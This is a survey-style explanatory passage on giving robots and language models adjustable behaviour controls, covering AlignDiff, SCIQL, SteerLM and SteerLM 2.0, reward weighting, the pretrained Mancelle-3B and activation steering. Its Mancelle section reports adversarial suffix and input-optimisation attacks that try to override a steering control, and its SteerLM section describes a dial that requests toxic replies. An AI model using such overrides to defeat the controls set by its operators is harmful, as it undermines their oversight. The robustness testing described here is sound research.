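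AlignDiff's attribute model is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it processes a whole clip at once. After training on the annotators' comparisons, it scores the rest of the dataset. For the walker, this dataset contained 3.2 million time steps from 32 policies trained for different speeds and heights. Dong and colleagues cut it into pieces of 32 steps, and the model labelled each piece with its levels of speed, torso height, stride, leg preference and humanness. Each piece then serves as an example of how to fulfil a request for those levels, as in upside-down reinforcement learning.

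Users rarely care about all five attributes. A request to AlignDiff therefore has two parts, the targets v and a mask m, which has a 1 for each attribute that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. The planner aims for a small masked error ‖(z(τ) − v) ∘ m‖, where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If someone requests only speed and stride, the robot may crouch or stand tall without penalty.

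A speed of 0 requests the slowest movement, so the network must be able to distinguish it from a masked speed, which means that speed doesn't matter. Dong and colleagues divide each scale into V steps and give every step of every attribute its own token. With V = 10, a speed of 0.35 becomes token 3. Stride is third on the list, so a stride of 0.35 becomes token 23. The network looks up a learned vector for each token and applies the mask only afterwards, so a speed of 0 stays distinct from a masked speed. During training, the program masks attributes at random so that the planner learns to handle requests that specify only some of them.

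The planner is a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. In training, the program adds random noise to a recorded piece of movement, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy piece and the request. At run time it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several passes until a movement remains. To strengthen the effect of the request, AlignDiff makes one prediction with it (ε_request) and one with every attribute masked (ε_free), and combines them:

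ε = ε_request + w (ε_request − ε_free).

With w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates the effect of the request. Dong and colleagues used 1.5 and observed that higher values make the robot change its behaviour faster but can produce plans it cannot carry out.

Before each action, AlignDiff generates several candidate plans that begin at the robot's current state. The attribute model scores them, and the robot executes the first action of the plan with the smallest masked error, then discards the rest of that plan. Suppose the request is speed 0.8 and stride 0.3, and two candidates score (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5). Their errors are 0.1 and 0.2, so the robot takes its next action from the first plan, which is slightly slower than requested.

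### How close AlignDiff comes

Dong and colleagues tested AlignDiff on a one-legged hopper, the walker and a humanoid, with random targets and masks. They compared it with three other ways of using the same attribute scores:

- behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions given the state and the request
- a Decision Transformer that reads the request in place of the desired return
- offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings alone, with a reward derived from the attribute model (Dong and colleagues regard this as an improved version of Guan and colleagues' method)

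For each run they measured the average gap between requested and achieved levels. They then plotted the share of runs below each size of gap and took the area under the curve. A larger area means closer matching, but the gap is on a logarithmic scale, so an area of 0.6 has no simple meaning by itself. These are the areas for models trained on human labels:

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | Offline reinforcement learning | AlignDiff |
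|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Walker | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |

AlignDiff also outperformed the other methods on every robot when scripts supplied the labels. On the hopper with these labels, about 90% of AlignDiff's runs came within 0.1 of the target on average, but only about 10% came within 0.02. The humanoid was hard for every method. Dong and colleagues report that the alternatives learned no useful policy for it, and AlignDiff's lead there is small.

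The comparison is biased towards AlignDiff because the attribute model used to choose among its plans also grades the results, while the other methods get no such selection at run time. Some of AlignDiff's lead could therefore come from plans that the attribute model overrates. But AlignDiff also did better in a separate test in which people sorted videos by level, so the grading doesn't explain the whole lead.

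Dong and colleagues mixed random movements into the walker data to test how much AlignDiff depends on clean recordings. Its area fell from 0.634 to 0.559 with 20% random data and to 0.384 with 50%. Offline reinforcement learning fell from 0.455 to 0.323 and 0.305 at the same levels. Behaviour cloning hardly changed, but its accuracy was already low. On the hopper, cutting the labels from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered AlignDiff's area only from 0.628 to 0.621, while cutting them to 500 lowered it to 0.526. Those labels were generated by scripts and contained no mistakes, so developers who rely on human annotators may not be able to cut as many.

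Because the planner has learned all targets in advance, a user can change the request without retraining, even while the robot is moving. In one test, the walker followed four successive settings in a single run. However, the planner is slow. With ten denoising passes, it took about 0.29 seconds to choose one action. The clips shown to annotators played 100 actions in about three seconds, so three seconds of walking at that pace need almost half a minute of computation. Five passes halved the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Three passes cut it to 0.09 seconds, still about three times too slow for the pace of the clips, and made matching noticeably worse.

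### Styles that have to coexist with a job

Some later researchers have dropped the adjustable control. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, object that approaches like AlignDiff need hand-engineered attributes for each environment. They retrain a game agent that already plays well towards one style, using only ten recorded episodes of that style. They train a reward model to score the recorded play above the agent's own.

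Using this reward directly made agents forget how to play. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so the agent is rewarded only for what it has yet to learn. They also phase in the new reward gradually while phasing out the game's reward. In 10 of 12 tests with simulated robots, the resulting agents came closer to the desired style than any alternative. The "human players" in those tests were agents trained on altered rewards. The method is limited as a control because every style needs its own training run, and ten episodes of cautious play don't provide a scale for requesting slightly less caution.

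*Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) keeps the control over attributes and adds a task. Short hand-written programs label each moment of a recording with a category, such as slow, medium or fast, and the policy takes the desired category as input. The paper's method, SCIQL, deals with requests that imitation alone can't teach the policy to meet. For example, imitation can't teach a humanoid lying on the floor to get up and run fast if no recording shows that transition.

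SCIQL instead learns to estimate how much of the requested style will follow from each action. It pairs recorded actions with styles from the whole dataset, including styles that don't appear in the same recording. It can therefore rate standing up as a good way to start running fast, because another recording goes from standing to running fast. On a dataset where the humanoid starts lying down, SCIQL showed the requested style 83.5% of the time, compared with at most 47.7% for earlier methods. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, it reached 78% to 79%, compared with at most 59%.

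To combine the style with good performance, Petitbois and colleagues use advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would normally achieve from that state. They weight each recorded action by

A_style + σ(A_style) · A_task,

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take an action with a task advantage of 1. If its style advantage is 2, then σ is 0.88 and nearly all of the task advantage counts. If its style advantage is −2, then σ is 0.12 and the task hardly matters. An action that helps the task but breaks the style therefore gains little.

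This raised task performance without hurting style in nearly all environments. When Petitbois and colleagues reversed the priority, performance rose further but style suffered, so the two still conflict. The method also handles only one kind of style at a time, such as speed or head height.

### Learning by practice, with weights

AlignDiff and SCIQL learn from recordings alone. If a simulator is available, the agent can instead practise under many settings. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), which concerns agents that work alongside people, describes the basic method. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random weight for each behaviour, gives the policy these weights as input, and adds reward terms that depend on them to the task reward. The policy learns to behave differently under different weights, which people can later set by hand.

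These weights are usually preference weights, not attribute targets. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such weights on a simulated humanoid that had to keep a given heading and speed. The user could weight low energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

The training algorithm has to merge these rewards, either early, by adding them into a single number before the agent learns from them, or late, by estimating a separate advantage for each style and then combining the advantages. Huang and colleagues swept each weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the slope of the rewards. With early merging, the slopes imply that a style's own reward rose by about 0.41 over the sweep, on a normalised scale, while the other styles shifted by about 0.26 each. With late merging, the figures were about 0.21 and 0.10. Early merging therefore gave stronger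 control but larger side effects (unrequested changes in other attributes).

Raising a weight did not always raise the reward. Depending on the method, the higher weight brought no higher reward in 15% to 21% of the pairs of settings in a sweep. The robot also fell in 7% to 8% of runs. In a second simulation framework, where the humanoid walked in a fixed direction, only 6% to 8% of pairs showed this problem, and falls were rare. Late merging again had smaller side effects, but early merging's advantage in strength almost disappeared, so the better choice seems to depend on the simulation setup.

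### Extending the range

A policy trained on recordings can rarely reach attribute values far beyond those in the recordings. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) widen this range with a loop. They score successful demonstrations by a rule, such as how few steps the robot needed, and sort them into four equal-sized groups labelled 0 to 3. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations with the label as an input. For a large pretrained robot model that accepts text, they put the label in the prompt, for example "quality level: 3".

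They then run the robot many times with its target set to level 3 and keep the successful attempts, scoring each by what it actually achieved. Next, they sort the whole collection again and train a new policy. As faster attempts accumulate, the cutoff for the top group rises.

The first policy in a simulated assembly task took an average of 194 steps at level 3 and 308 at level 0, and the middle levels fell in between. After five rounds, level 3 took about 120 steps. The order of the levels held in every round, although all the new data came from requests for the top level. To check whether the improvement could come from sampling more attempts, Kang and colleagues also drew 1,800 attempts from the first policy without retraining it. In a test of smoothness, none of the successful attempts was as smooth as the final policy's median attempt.

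The method also worked on physical robots. When a robot carried wine glasses on a tray, the average tilt was 27% lower than with plain imitation, and its success rate rose from 30.7% to 42.0% over the rounds. A robot trained for speed picked up 13.0 cans a minute from a conveyor belt, compared with 8.2 for plain imitation.

Kang and colleagues argue that their method overcomes the trade-off between style and task success, but their comparison with SCIQL only partly supports this. In all eight combinations of task and attribute, their policy did better than SCIQL on the attribute (speed, smoothness or efficiency), but in four it completed the task less often.

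The labels also change meaning over the rounds. Level 3 after five rounds is a different behaviour from level 3 at the start, so Kang and colleagues train each policy from scratch. A user who was used to level 2 would have to learn the scale again. The scale is also coarse, which appears to help. When Kang and colleagues used exact scores as targets, the robot was slower, and with more than four levels it was slightly faster but failed more often. They suggest that a coarse level gives the policy many examples to learn from, whereas an exact score may have only a few.

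### Bringing people back in

SCIQL and the method of Kang and colleagues both measure attributes with rules, which are exact and take little effort to apply but can't measure a quality that nobody can write a rule for. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) returns to human comparisons and lets annotators name the attributes. An annotator watches two complete attempts at a task such as setting a table, and can compare them on speed, carefulness or the formality of the result. One attribute model covers all of these because it takes the attribute's name as text, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same.

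The policy then learns by imitation, taking the attributes' names and each attempt's scores as inputs. The raw scores have no limits, so a user could easily request a value far outside the data. Torne and colleagues therefore rescale each attribute by its average and spread in the dataset, so that a target of 1 means one standard deviation above the average attempt.

On four tasks with a physical robot arm and two in simulation, their policies did 38 percentage points better than policies trained on success alone or on a single overall preference. This is evidence that attribute-by-attribute judgments are good training data. The evidence for graded control is weaker, because the user in their steering tests chooses between outcomes instead of setting a level on a scale. The user has the robot put a cube into one of three bowls, or a nut on the left peg instead of the right.

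Torne and colleagues can also improve their policy over several rounds, as Kang and colleagues do, but each round needs new human comparisons. A scoring rule can label any number of new attempts without further human input.

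## How is a language model trained to hit attribute targets?

A robot's policy needs an extra input for attribute targets, but a language model already takes text as input, so developers can write the targets into the prompt. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to follow such targets. They wanted an alternative to RLHF that was easier to train and let users control some settings. (This is Yi Dong of NVIDIA; AlignDiff is by a different Dong and team.)

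SteerLM uses only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good and bad answers alike, so developers often throw the bad ones away, whereas SteerLM keeps them and labels them as bad.

### The four steps of SteerLM

The first step is to train an attribute model on Open Assistant, the dataset that volunteers rated. Each answer in it has 13 ratings between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven and dropped those that no user would want to raise, such as hate speech. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the results as a line of text. One such line begins like this:

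`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0`

The rest of the line gives 5 for helpfulness and 0 for both violence and inappropriateness. The whole line describes a very funny answer of middling quality. The attribute model is a language model that takes the prompt x and the answer y and predicts the line v token by token. Training minimises −Σ log P(vₜ | x, y, v₍<ₜ₎), where v₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the line before vₜ, so the humour score can depend on the quality score before it.

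In the second step, the attribute model labels answers that have no attribute ratings, including 348,600 conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. It also relabels Open Assistant, replacing the human ratings it learned from with its own predictions. This makes the labels more consistent, because some volunteers were stricter than others and a model trained on all their ratings applies one standard throughout.

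The third step trains the model that will answer users. Given the prompt x and the attribute line v, the model learns to produce the answer y by minimising −Σ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₍<ₜ₎). A rude answer with the right label is useful because it is a correct example of how to respond to a request for toxicity 7. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses poor episodes in the same way.

The fourth step adds examples at the top of the scale. Dong and colleagues list the attribute combinations in the data with quality 9, draw from them at random, and have the language model write several answers to each prompt. The attribute model scores these answers, and the language model trains on them in a second round. Each answer is labelled with the scores it received rather than those requested, so an answer that scores 5 for humour when the request was 9 becomes an example of humour 5.

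After that, a user changes the model's behaviour by editing the numbers. The usual setting is 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else.

### What the labels contribute

Dong and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributed by adding the ingredients one at a time to a model with 43 billion parameters. They tested the model on 80 prompts covering writing, general knowledge, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 read the model's answer next to one from ChatGPT 3.5 and scored each from 1 to 10. The last column shows the model's total score divided by ChatGPT's.

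| Training | Model's total | ChatGPT 3.5's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant answers without labels | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7% |
| With human attribute labels | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2% |
| With extra training on 3,400 top-quality answers | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
| With predicted labels instead of human ones | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7% |
| With further datasets | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7% |
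| With the second round on the model's own answers | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |

The human labels account for most of the improvement, at 16.5 percentage points. With them, the model can be asked for the kind of answer that volunteers rated highest, rather than imitating the average volunteer's answer as it does without them.

Replacing human labels with predicted ones added another 4.6 points, which supports the idea that the attribute model evens out differences between raters. But roughly half of that gain comes from a drop in ChatGPT's total, which changes from row to row because GPT-4 scores the two answers together and gives ChatGPT a lower score when the other answer is stronger. When Dong and colleagues added further datasets, their model's total fell slightly, and its ratio to ChatGPT's total rose only because ChatGPT's fell more. The small gains at the bottom of the table are therefore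 uncertain.

GPT-4 also tends to prefer longer answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Twelve volunteers who ranked the answers without knowing their source also favoured SteerLM. Its estimated win rate against ChatGPT 3.5 was 59%, but the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap widely.

All of these comparisons used the usual setting of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for the rest. They show that attribute labels can improve answers, but they don't test whether the answers change when a user changes one of these numbers.

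### Changing one number

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity setting on the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. They set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9 and scored the replies with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier whose scale runs from 0 to 1. The mean scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, respectively. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066 on the same prompts.

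The mean Perspective score rose with the toxicity setting, but only by 0.04 from one end of the scale to the other, and more than half of that rise came between 0 and 3. Perspective and SteerLM use different scales, so a setting of 9 need not produce a score of 0.9, but one would expect the most toxic setting to score well above 0.104. The mean also doesn't show how individual replies changed. A rise of 0.04 could mean that four replies in a hundred went from harmless to extremely toxic, or that all hundred became slightly more toxic.

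The only evidence for humour is example responses to two prompts. When asked "Tell me a joke", the model told one at humour 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any jokes. That is closer to a switch than a scale, and the reply at 6 is unhelpful as well as unfunny. The other prompt asked for a good way to spend a day. Between 0 and 3 the model listed activities, at 6 it added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" The change looks more gradual here. Two prompts are too few to show how the setting behaves in general.

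### Why an answer can miss its target

SteerLM's training never compares the requested scores with the scores of what the model writes. In the third step, the loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to a recorded answer. Suppose the recorded answer explains the tides and has a high humour score. Most of its words, such as "moon" and "gravity", are predictable from the question, and the humour score helps to predict only a few. The model can therefore nearly ignore the score with only a small increase in loss, much as the original Decision Transformer could nearly ignore the requested return.

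The fourth step does score the model's own answers, but it relabels every miss as a correct example of some other request, so training gives the model no signal that it missed. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues, who include several of SteerLM's developers, acknowledge that the original method doesn't explicitly make answers follow the requested attributes. They propose a successor, SteerLM 2.0, which starts from a definition of what the model should do when given a target.

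### Bayes' rule as a training goal

Suppose a user asks a question x and requests attribute levels a. One could write down the probability that an answer y comes up together with the levels a in two ways:

P(y | a, x) · P(a | x) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

Dividing by P(a | x) gives Bayes' rule. Since P(a | x) is the same for every answer, it only rescales the result, so

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x).

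The left side is the probability that a steerable model should assign to each answer, given the question and the requested scores. For the right side, an ordinary language model that receives no attribute settings provides P(y | x), and the attribute model provides P(a | x, y), the probability that answer y deserves those scores.

Take a request for a short answer and suppose that only three answers are possible.

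| Answer | Ordinary probability P(y \| x) | Probability of fitting the request P(a \| x, y) | Product | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Short | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives the last column. The long answer's probability falls from 60% to 23%. The short answer's probability triples, but the medium answer is now the most likely because the ordinary model gave it a much higher probability than the short one.

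The goal is therefore a compromise between fitting the request and writing what the model would normally write. In this example, the chance that an answer fits the request rises from 26% to 45%, so even a perfectly trained model would fail more than half the time. The compromise is useful because a model trained only to match the requested attributes could respond to a request for brevity with three words of nonsense. But SteerLM 2.0 has no setting for how strictly to follow the request. AlignDiff has a similar setting for robots, the guidance weight w.

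### Training towards that goal

The attribute model from HelpSteer2 outputs a single number per attribute, such as 2.0 for verbosity, but the formula needs a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues rescale the number to a value r between 0 and 1 and spread it out with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to that range, with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r. The probability of a level is the area under the curve within that level's interval. For a verbosity of 2.0, r is 0.5 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. They chose 24 to match the spread in the training data.

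A real question has far too many possible answers to list, so training works with samples. For each prompt, the original SteerLM model writes ten answers. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, the developer documentation for the method, lists the three probabilities that training needs for each one: P(a | x, y) from the attribute model, P(y | x) from the ordinary model, and Q′(y | a, x), the probability that the original SteerLM model gave to the answer. Each answer then gets a weight

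wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x).

The division corrects for how often the original model writes each answer. A common answer turns up in many samples, so each copy should count for less. The program scales the weights to add up to 1 and compares them with the share bᵢ that the model in training gives to each answer, computed in the same way. Training makes an answer more likely if wᵢ is larger than bᵢ and less likely if wᵢ is smaller.

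In the same example, suppose the original SteerLM model gives the long, medium and short answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and each appears once in the sample. The weights are 0.06/0.4, 0.12/0.4 and 0.08/0.2, or 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. They become 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47 when scaled to sum to 1. Training starts from a copy of the original model, so each answer's current share is one third. Training therefore makes the long answer much less likely, the medium one slightly more likely and the short one clearly more likely. Unlike SteerLM's fourth step, this procedure uses the requested levels throughout, so an answer that misses them loses probability.

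### What SteerLM 2.0 has shown so far

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of this training on 20,000 prompts, starting from the open model Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, a set of demanding two-part tasks that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the original SteerLM method scored 8.17. SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two, the highest score of any method they compared. But they had also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, and SteerLM 2.0 did no better than the original on the three other benchmarks.

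They trained SteerLM 2.0 on a single combination of targets (4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity). They say that in theory one should sample many combinations, but their aim was to get good answers. None of the benchmarks checks whether a request for verbosity 1 gives a shorter answer than a request for verbosity 3, or whether either answer lands near its target. The work therefore gives a sound definition of following a target but doesn't report steering error.

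The team set verbosity to 2, but had used 4 for models trained on the first HelpSteer dataset. They attribute the change to the longer and more complex answers in HelpSteer2, so a user who moved from one model to the other would have to relearn what verbosity 4 produces.

### Settings that say how much an attribute counts

SteerLM's numbers are attribute targets. Many other methods for language models take preference weights instead, which add up to 1. With weights of 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, the usual goal is to maximise

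0.7 · r_humour + 0.3 · r_helpful,

where each r is the score from a reward model. Reinforcement learning also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The direct approach needs a new training run for every choice of weights. Another approach, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, found a method that needs less compute and includes a model like SteerLM. They score each example answer with several reward models and write the scores into the prompt. The model learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce answers with the stated scores, so it can take scores as targets. A formula calculates these targets from the user's weights, so the user doesn't set them directly.

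With N rewards, any reward whose weight is at least 1/N gets the highest value in the training data as its target. A reward with a smaller weight w gets

target = N · w · (highest − lowest) + lowest.

If humour has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, the humour target is its maximum. If helpfulness scores range from −2 to 3, the helpfulness target is 2 × 0.3 × 5 − 2 = 1, which is 60% of the way up the range. If the weights are equal, both targets are at their maximum. A simpler formula that places each target in proportion to its weight would set both at the midpoint of their scales, although the model may be able to do better on both. Yang and colleagues tried that formula and got worse results.

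Few training answers score highly on several rewards at once, so the method adds a further stage. The model writes answers to requests with all targets but one at the maximum, and the program discards answers that fall below a threshold on every reward. The model then trains on the rest.

In tests on an assistant task and a summarisation task, this method gave better trade-offs than either Rewarded Soups or separate training runs. For two rewards and five choices of weights, it took 153 hours of GPU time, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for separate runs. Yang and colleagues argue that SteerLM's whole-number scale may stop a model from generalising to higher scores, and they use one decimal place instead. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' robots did better with coarse levels.

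*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) puts the weights into the network instead of the prompt. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper on adjustable caution, the method feeds them into the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Changing a weight therefore changes the network's calculation directly, so the model doesn't have to interpret a number in the prompt. A single model is trained on many weightings, with the weighted sum as the reward for each. On two summarisation datasets, the resulting models achieved better trade-offs than existing methods.

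Developers can also reuse models they have already trained at a few weights. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares using the model with the nearest weight with blending the two models on either side. If models were trained at weights of 0.2 and 0.6 and the user wants 0.5, the blend takes a quarter of its added parameters from the 0.2 model and three quarters from the 0.6 model. Blending needs no new training, but the result may not behave like a model trained at 0.5.

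### What a weight cannot request

A small change in weights can abruptly change an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent can catch one fish or gather one piece of wood each minute. If wood has a weight of 0.51 and fish 0.49, the agent gets the highest weighted total by gathering only wood, but if the weights are swapped, it does best by catching only fish. No weighting makes an even split the single best choice, whereas a user who sets targets could request five of each. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a similar fishing and wood-gathering task with nine different weightings, and one of the two activities often dominated.

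Multi-Objective Control adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. Setting the weights to 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness then also pulls the humour reward towards 0.7 and the helpfulness reward towards 0.3. The weights therefore act partly as targets, but they must add up to 1, so a user can't request 0.7 for both. The weights also have no natural meaning on the reward models' scales.

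He and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match in order, to check whether the balance between the rewards followed the order of the weights. Their language model scored 1.00 both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91, and Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96. Separate training runs also scored 1.00, though with five settings instead of eleven. These are good results for order, but tau does not measure distance, and reward models produced all the scores.

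Weights work well when a user wants as much as possible of several attributes that conflict. Someone who wants a summary to be faithful first and pleasant to read second can express that priority with weights, without knowing what scores are possible for that article. Setting targets would require that knowledge. If the user asks for 4 on both attributes and the model can't manage it, the targets alone don't determine which score should be lower.

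Targets suit requests for a moderate amount of an attribute. Someone who wants a somewhat formal email doesn't want the most formal email that is still polite, and changing a weight only moves the result to wherever the reward models and the starting model balance. The formula that Rewards-in-Context uses to convert weights into targets has this limit. At least one of the N weights is always 1/N or more, so at least one target is always at its maximum. No choice of weights requests medium humour together with medium helpfulness, although the model can be given those targets directly.

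### Building the control in from the start

All the methods so far add the control after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, argue that this is too late. A prompt carries both the user's settings and the text the model is working on, so later text can override the settings. They write the probability of the next token as

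P(next | text) = Σ_f P(next | text, f) · P(f | text),

where f is the kind of text, such as an encyclopaedia article or a forum post. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, so a few forum-like sentences can push it into writing like a forum. If f arrives as a separate input, the last factor drops out and the text can't change it.

Mancelle-3B is a model with 3 billion parameters trained in this way. Like CTRL in 2019, it receives a description of the text during pretraining. CTRL's codes marked where a whole document came from, whereas Mancelle's signal describes the content of each short segment. A separate encoder processes the signal, and the part of the network that writes text can use the encoder's output but can't alter the encoder.

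The training signal comes from another language model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks that model's internal activity into 65,536 features, of which only a few are active at once. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which features respond consistently to something recognisable, and 16,261 passed. Castillo and colleagues grouped similar features and selected 844 groups. For each segment of training text, the program picks some groups that are active and some that are not, and leaves the rest unspecified, much like a mask in AlignDiff.

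They also cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to unrelated ones. After such a cut, the earlier text predicts what comes next poorly, so the model has to rely on the signal. This addresses the weakness in SteerLM's training, where the prompt alone predicts most of the answer.

People supplied none of the training signal. The researchers checked 150 features by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna on about 80%. The conversations for later fine-tuning on steered replies came from GPT-4.1-mini. Three people rated 150 of the final outputs. Their scores for how strongly a requested concept was present exactly matched the model judge's in 60% of cases, while pairs of human raters matched each other in 54%.

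### How the pretrained control compares

A user can steer Mancelle-3B towards a concept by supplying either a one-sentence description or example texts with and without the concept. From the examples, the program computes the average difference in the signal. Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts, such as terms related to connections in electrical circuits, on ten unrelated instructions each. A model judge gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

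Their closest baseline is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. They fine-tuned two versions of it on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B. The first version's prompt followed SteerLM's style, listing up to four of Mancelle's feature groups with a level for each. The second version's prompt had a plain-language instruction naming the concept. For 50 of the concepts, an attacker had up to eight tries at writing a suffix to remove the concept. The last column gives the share of the concept score that remained after these attacks.

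| Model and control | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Pythia, SteerLM style | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Pythia, trained on instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Pythia, instruction without that training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% |
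| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction only | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |

Without an attacker, pretraining gives little advantage over SteerLM-style fine-tuning. Given a description, Mancelle-3B expresses the concept about as strongly as the SteerLM-style model and does slightly worse on the other two scores. Mancelle-3B scores higher when given the examples, but the SteerLM-style model never received them. Pythia trained on plain instructions does best, though Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia because its instructions have the same form in training and testing.

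The difference appears under attack, and it grows when a stronger attacker can optimise the model's numerical input directly. Against this attacker, Mancelle-3B keeps 81% of its concept score, while the two fine-tuned Pythia models keep between 33% and 42%. Attacks that write into the model's internal values weaken Mancelle's control about as much as they weaken control added after training.

Pythia differs from Mancelle in its pretraining data as well as its design, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two small models on the same data with the same recipe, one with the separate channel (412 million parameters) and one ordinary model (399 million). After the attacks on their input, the model with the channel had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model's scores were at most 0.83. This comparison is better evidence that the separate channel makes the control harder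 to override.

The results are less encouraging for someone who wants a specific level of an attribute. Mancelle's strength setting had almost no effect over the first third of its range. When Mancelle steered from examples, the concept score was 0.27 at strength 0 and 0.29 at 2, then rose to 0.57 at 4 and 1.31 at 6, the highest strength tested. A user could use such a curve to calibrate the setting, but the setting specifies a strength rather than a target level, and the training signal only marks features as active or inactive. The experiment didn't test graded requests in the SteerLM-style baseline either, because the program fixed the levels from the concept's description.

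Pretraining with a signal also takes a lot of extra computation, because the text must be labelled. Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than Pythia on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeating a relatively small dataset nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

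## Can a control be added to a model that is already trained?

Developers can add a control to a trained model through activation steering, and can remove it at any time. A program changes the values that the model calculates while it writes, but leaves the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, as they are. Fine-tuning changes those parameters, and few developers can pretrain a model again just to give it a control like Mancelle's.

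### Average, subtract, add

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Activation steering assumes that a quality such as joy corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. If so, moving the activations in that direction should make the model's output more joyful.

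To find such directions, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used about 54,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. They ran the comments through a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and averaged the activations at each layer, separately for each emotion. The vector for joy is the average for joyful comments minus the average for the s other categories c₁ to cₛ:

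v = ā(joy) − (1/s) Σⱼ ā(cⱼ).

While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations a at each layer:

â = a + λv.

Suppose each list held only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for joyful comments and (1, 2) for the others. The vector v is then (2, −1). With λ = 0.15, the program adds (0.3, −0.15) at every token, and with λ = 0 the model writes as usual.

The method needs only one pass through the labelled examples and no training. It can also capture differences that people recognise but can't put into words. But joyful comments may differ from fearful ones in topic as well as tone, and the vector will include both differences. A common variant, contrastive activation addition, reduces this problem. As *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes it, this variant subtracts the activations for one answer from those for an opposite answer to the same prompt,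 then averages the differences over many prompts. Because the two answers share a prompt, much of the topic cancels out.

### A strength is not a level

The multiplier λ sets how far the activations move, measured in lengths of v. It does not specify how joyful the text will be, so it is neither an attribute target nor a preference weight. If λ = 0.15 produces mildly joyful text, λ = 0.3 will not necessarily produce text twice as joyful, and 0.15 may have almost no effect for another emotion.

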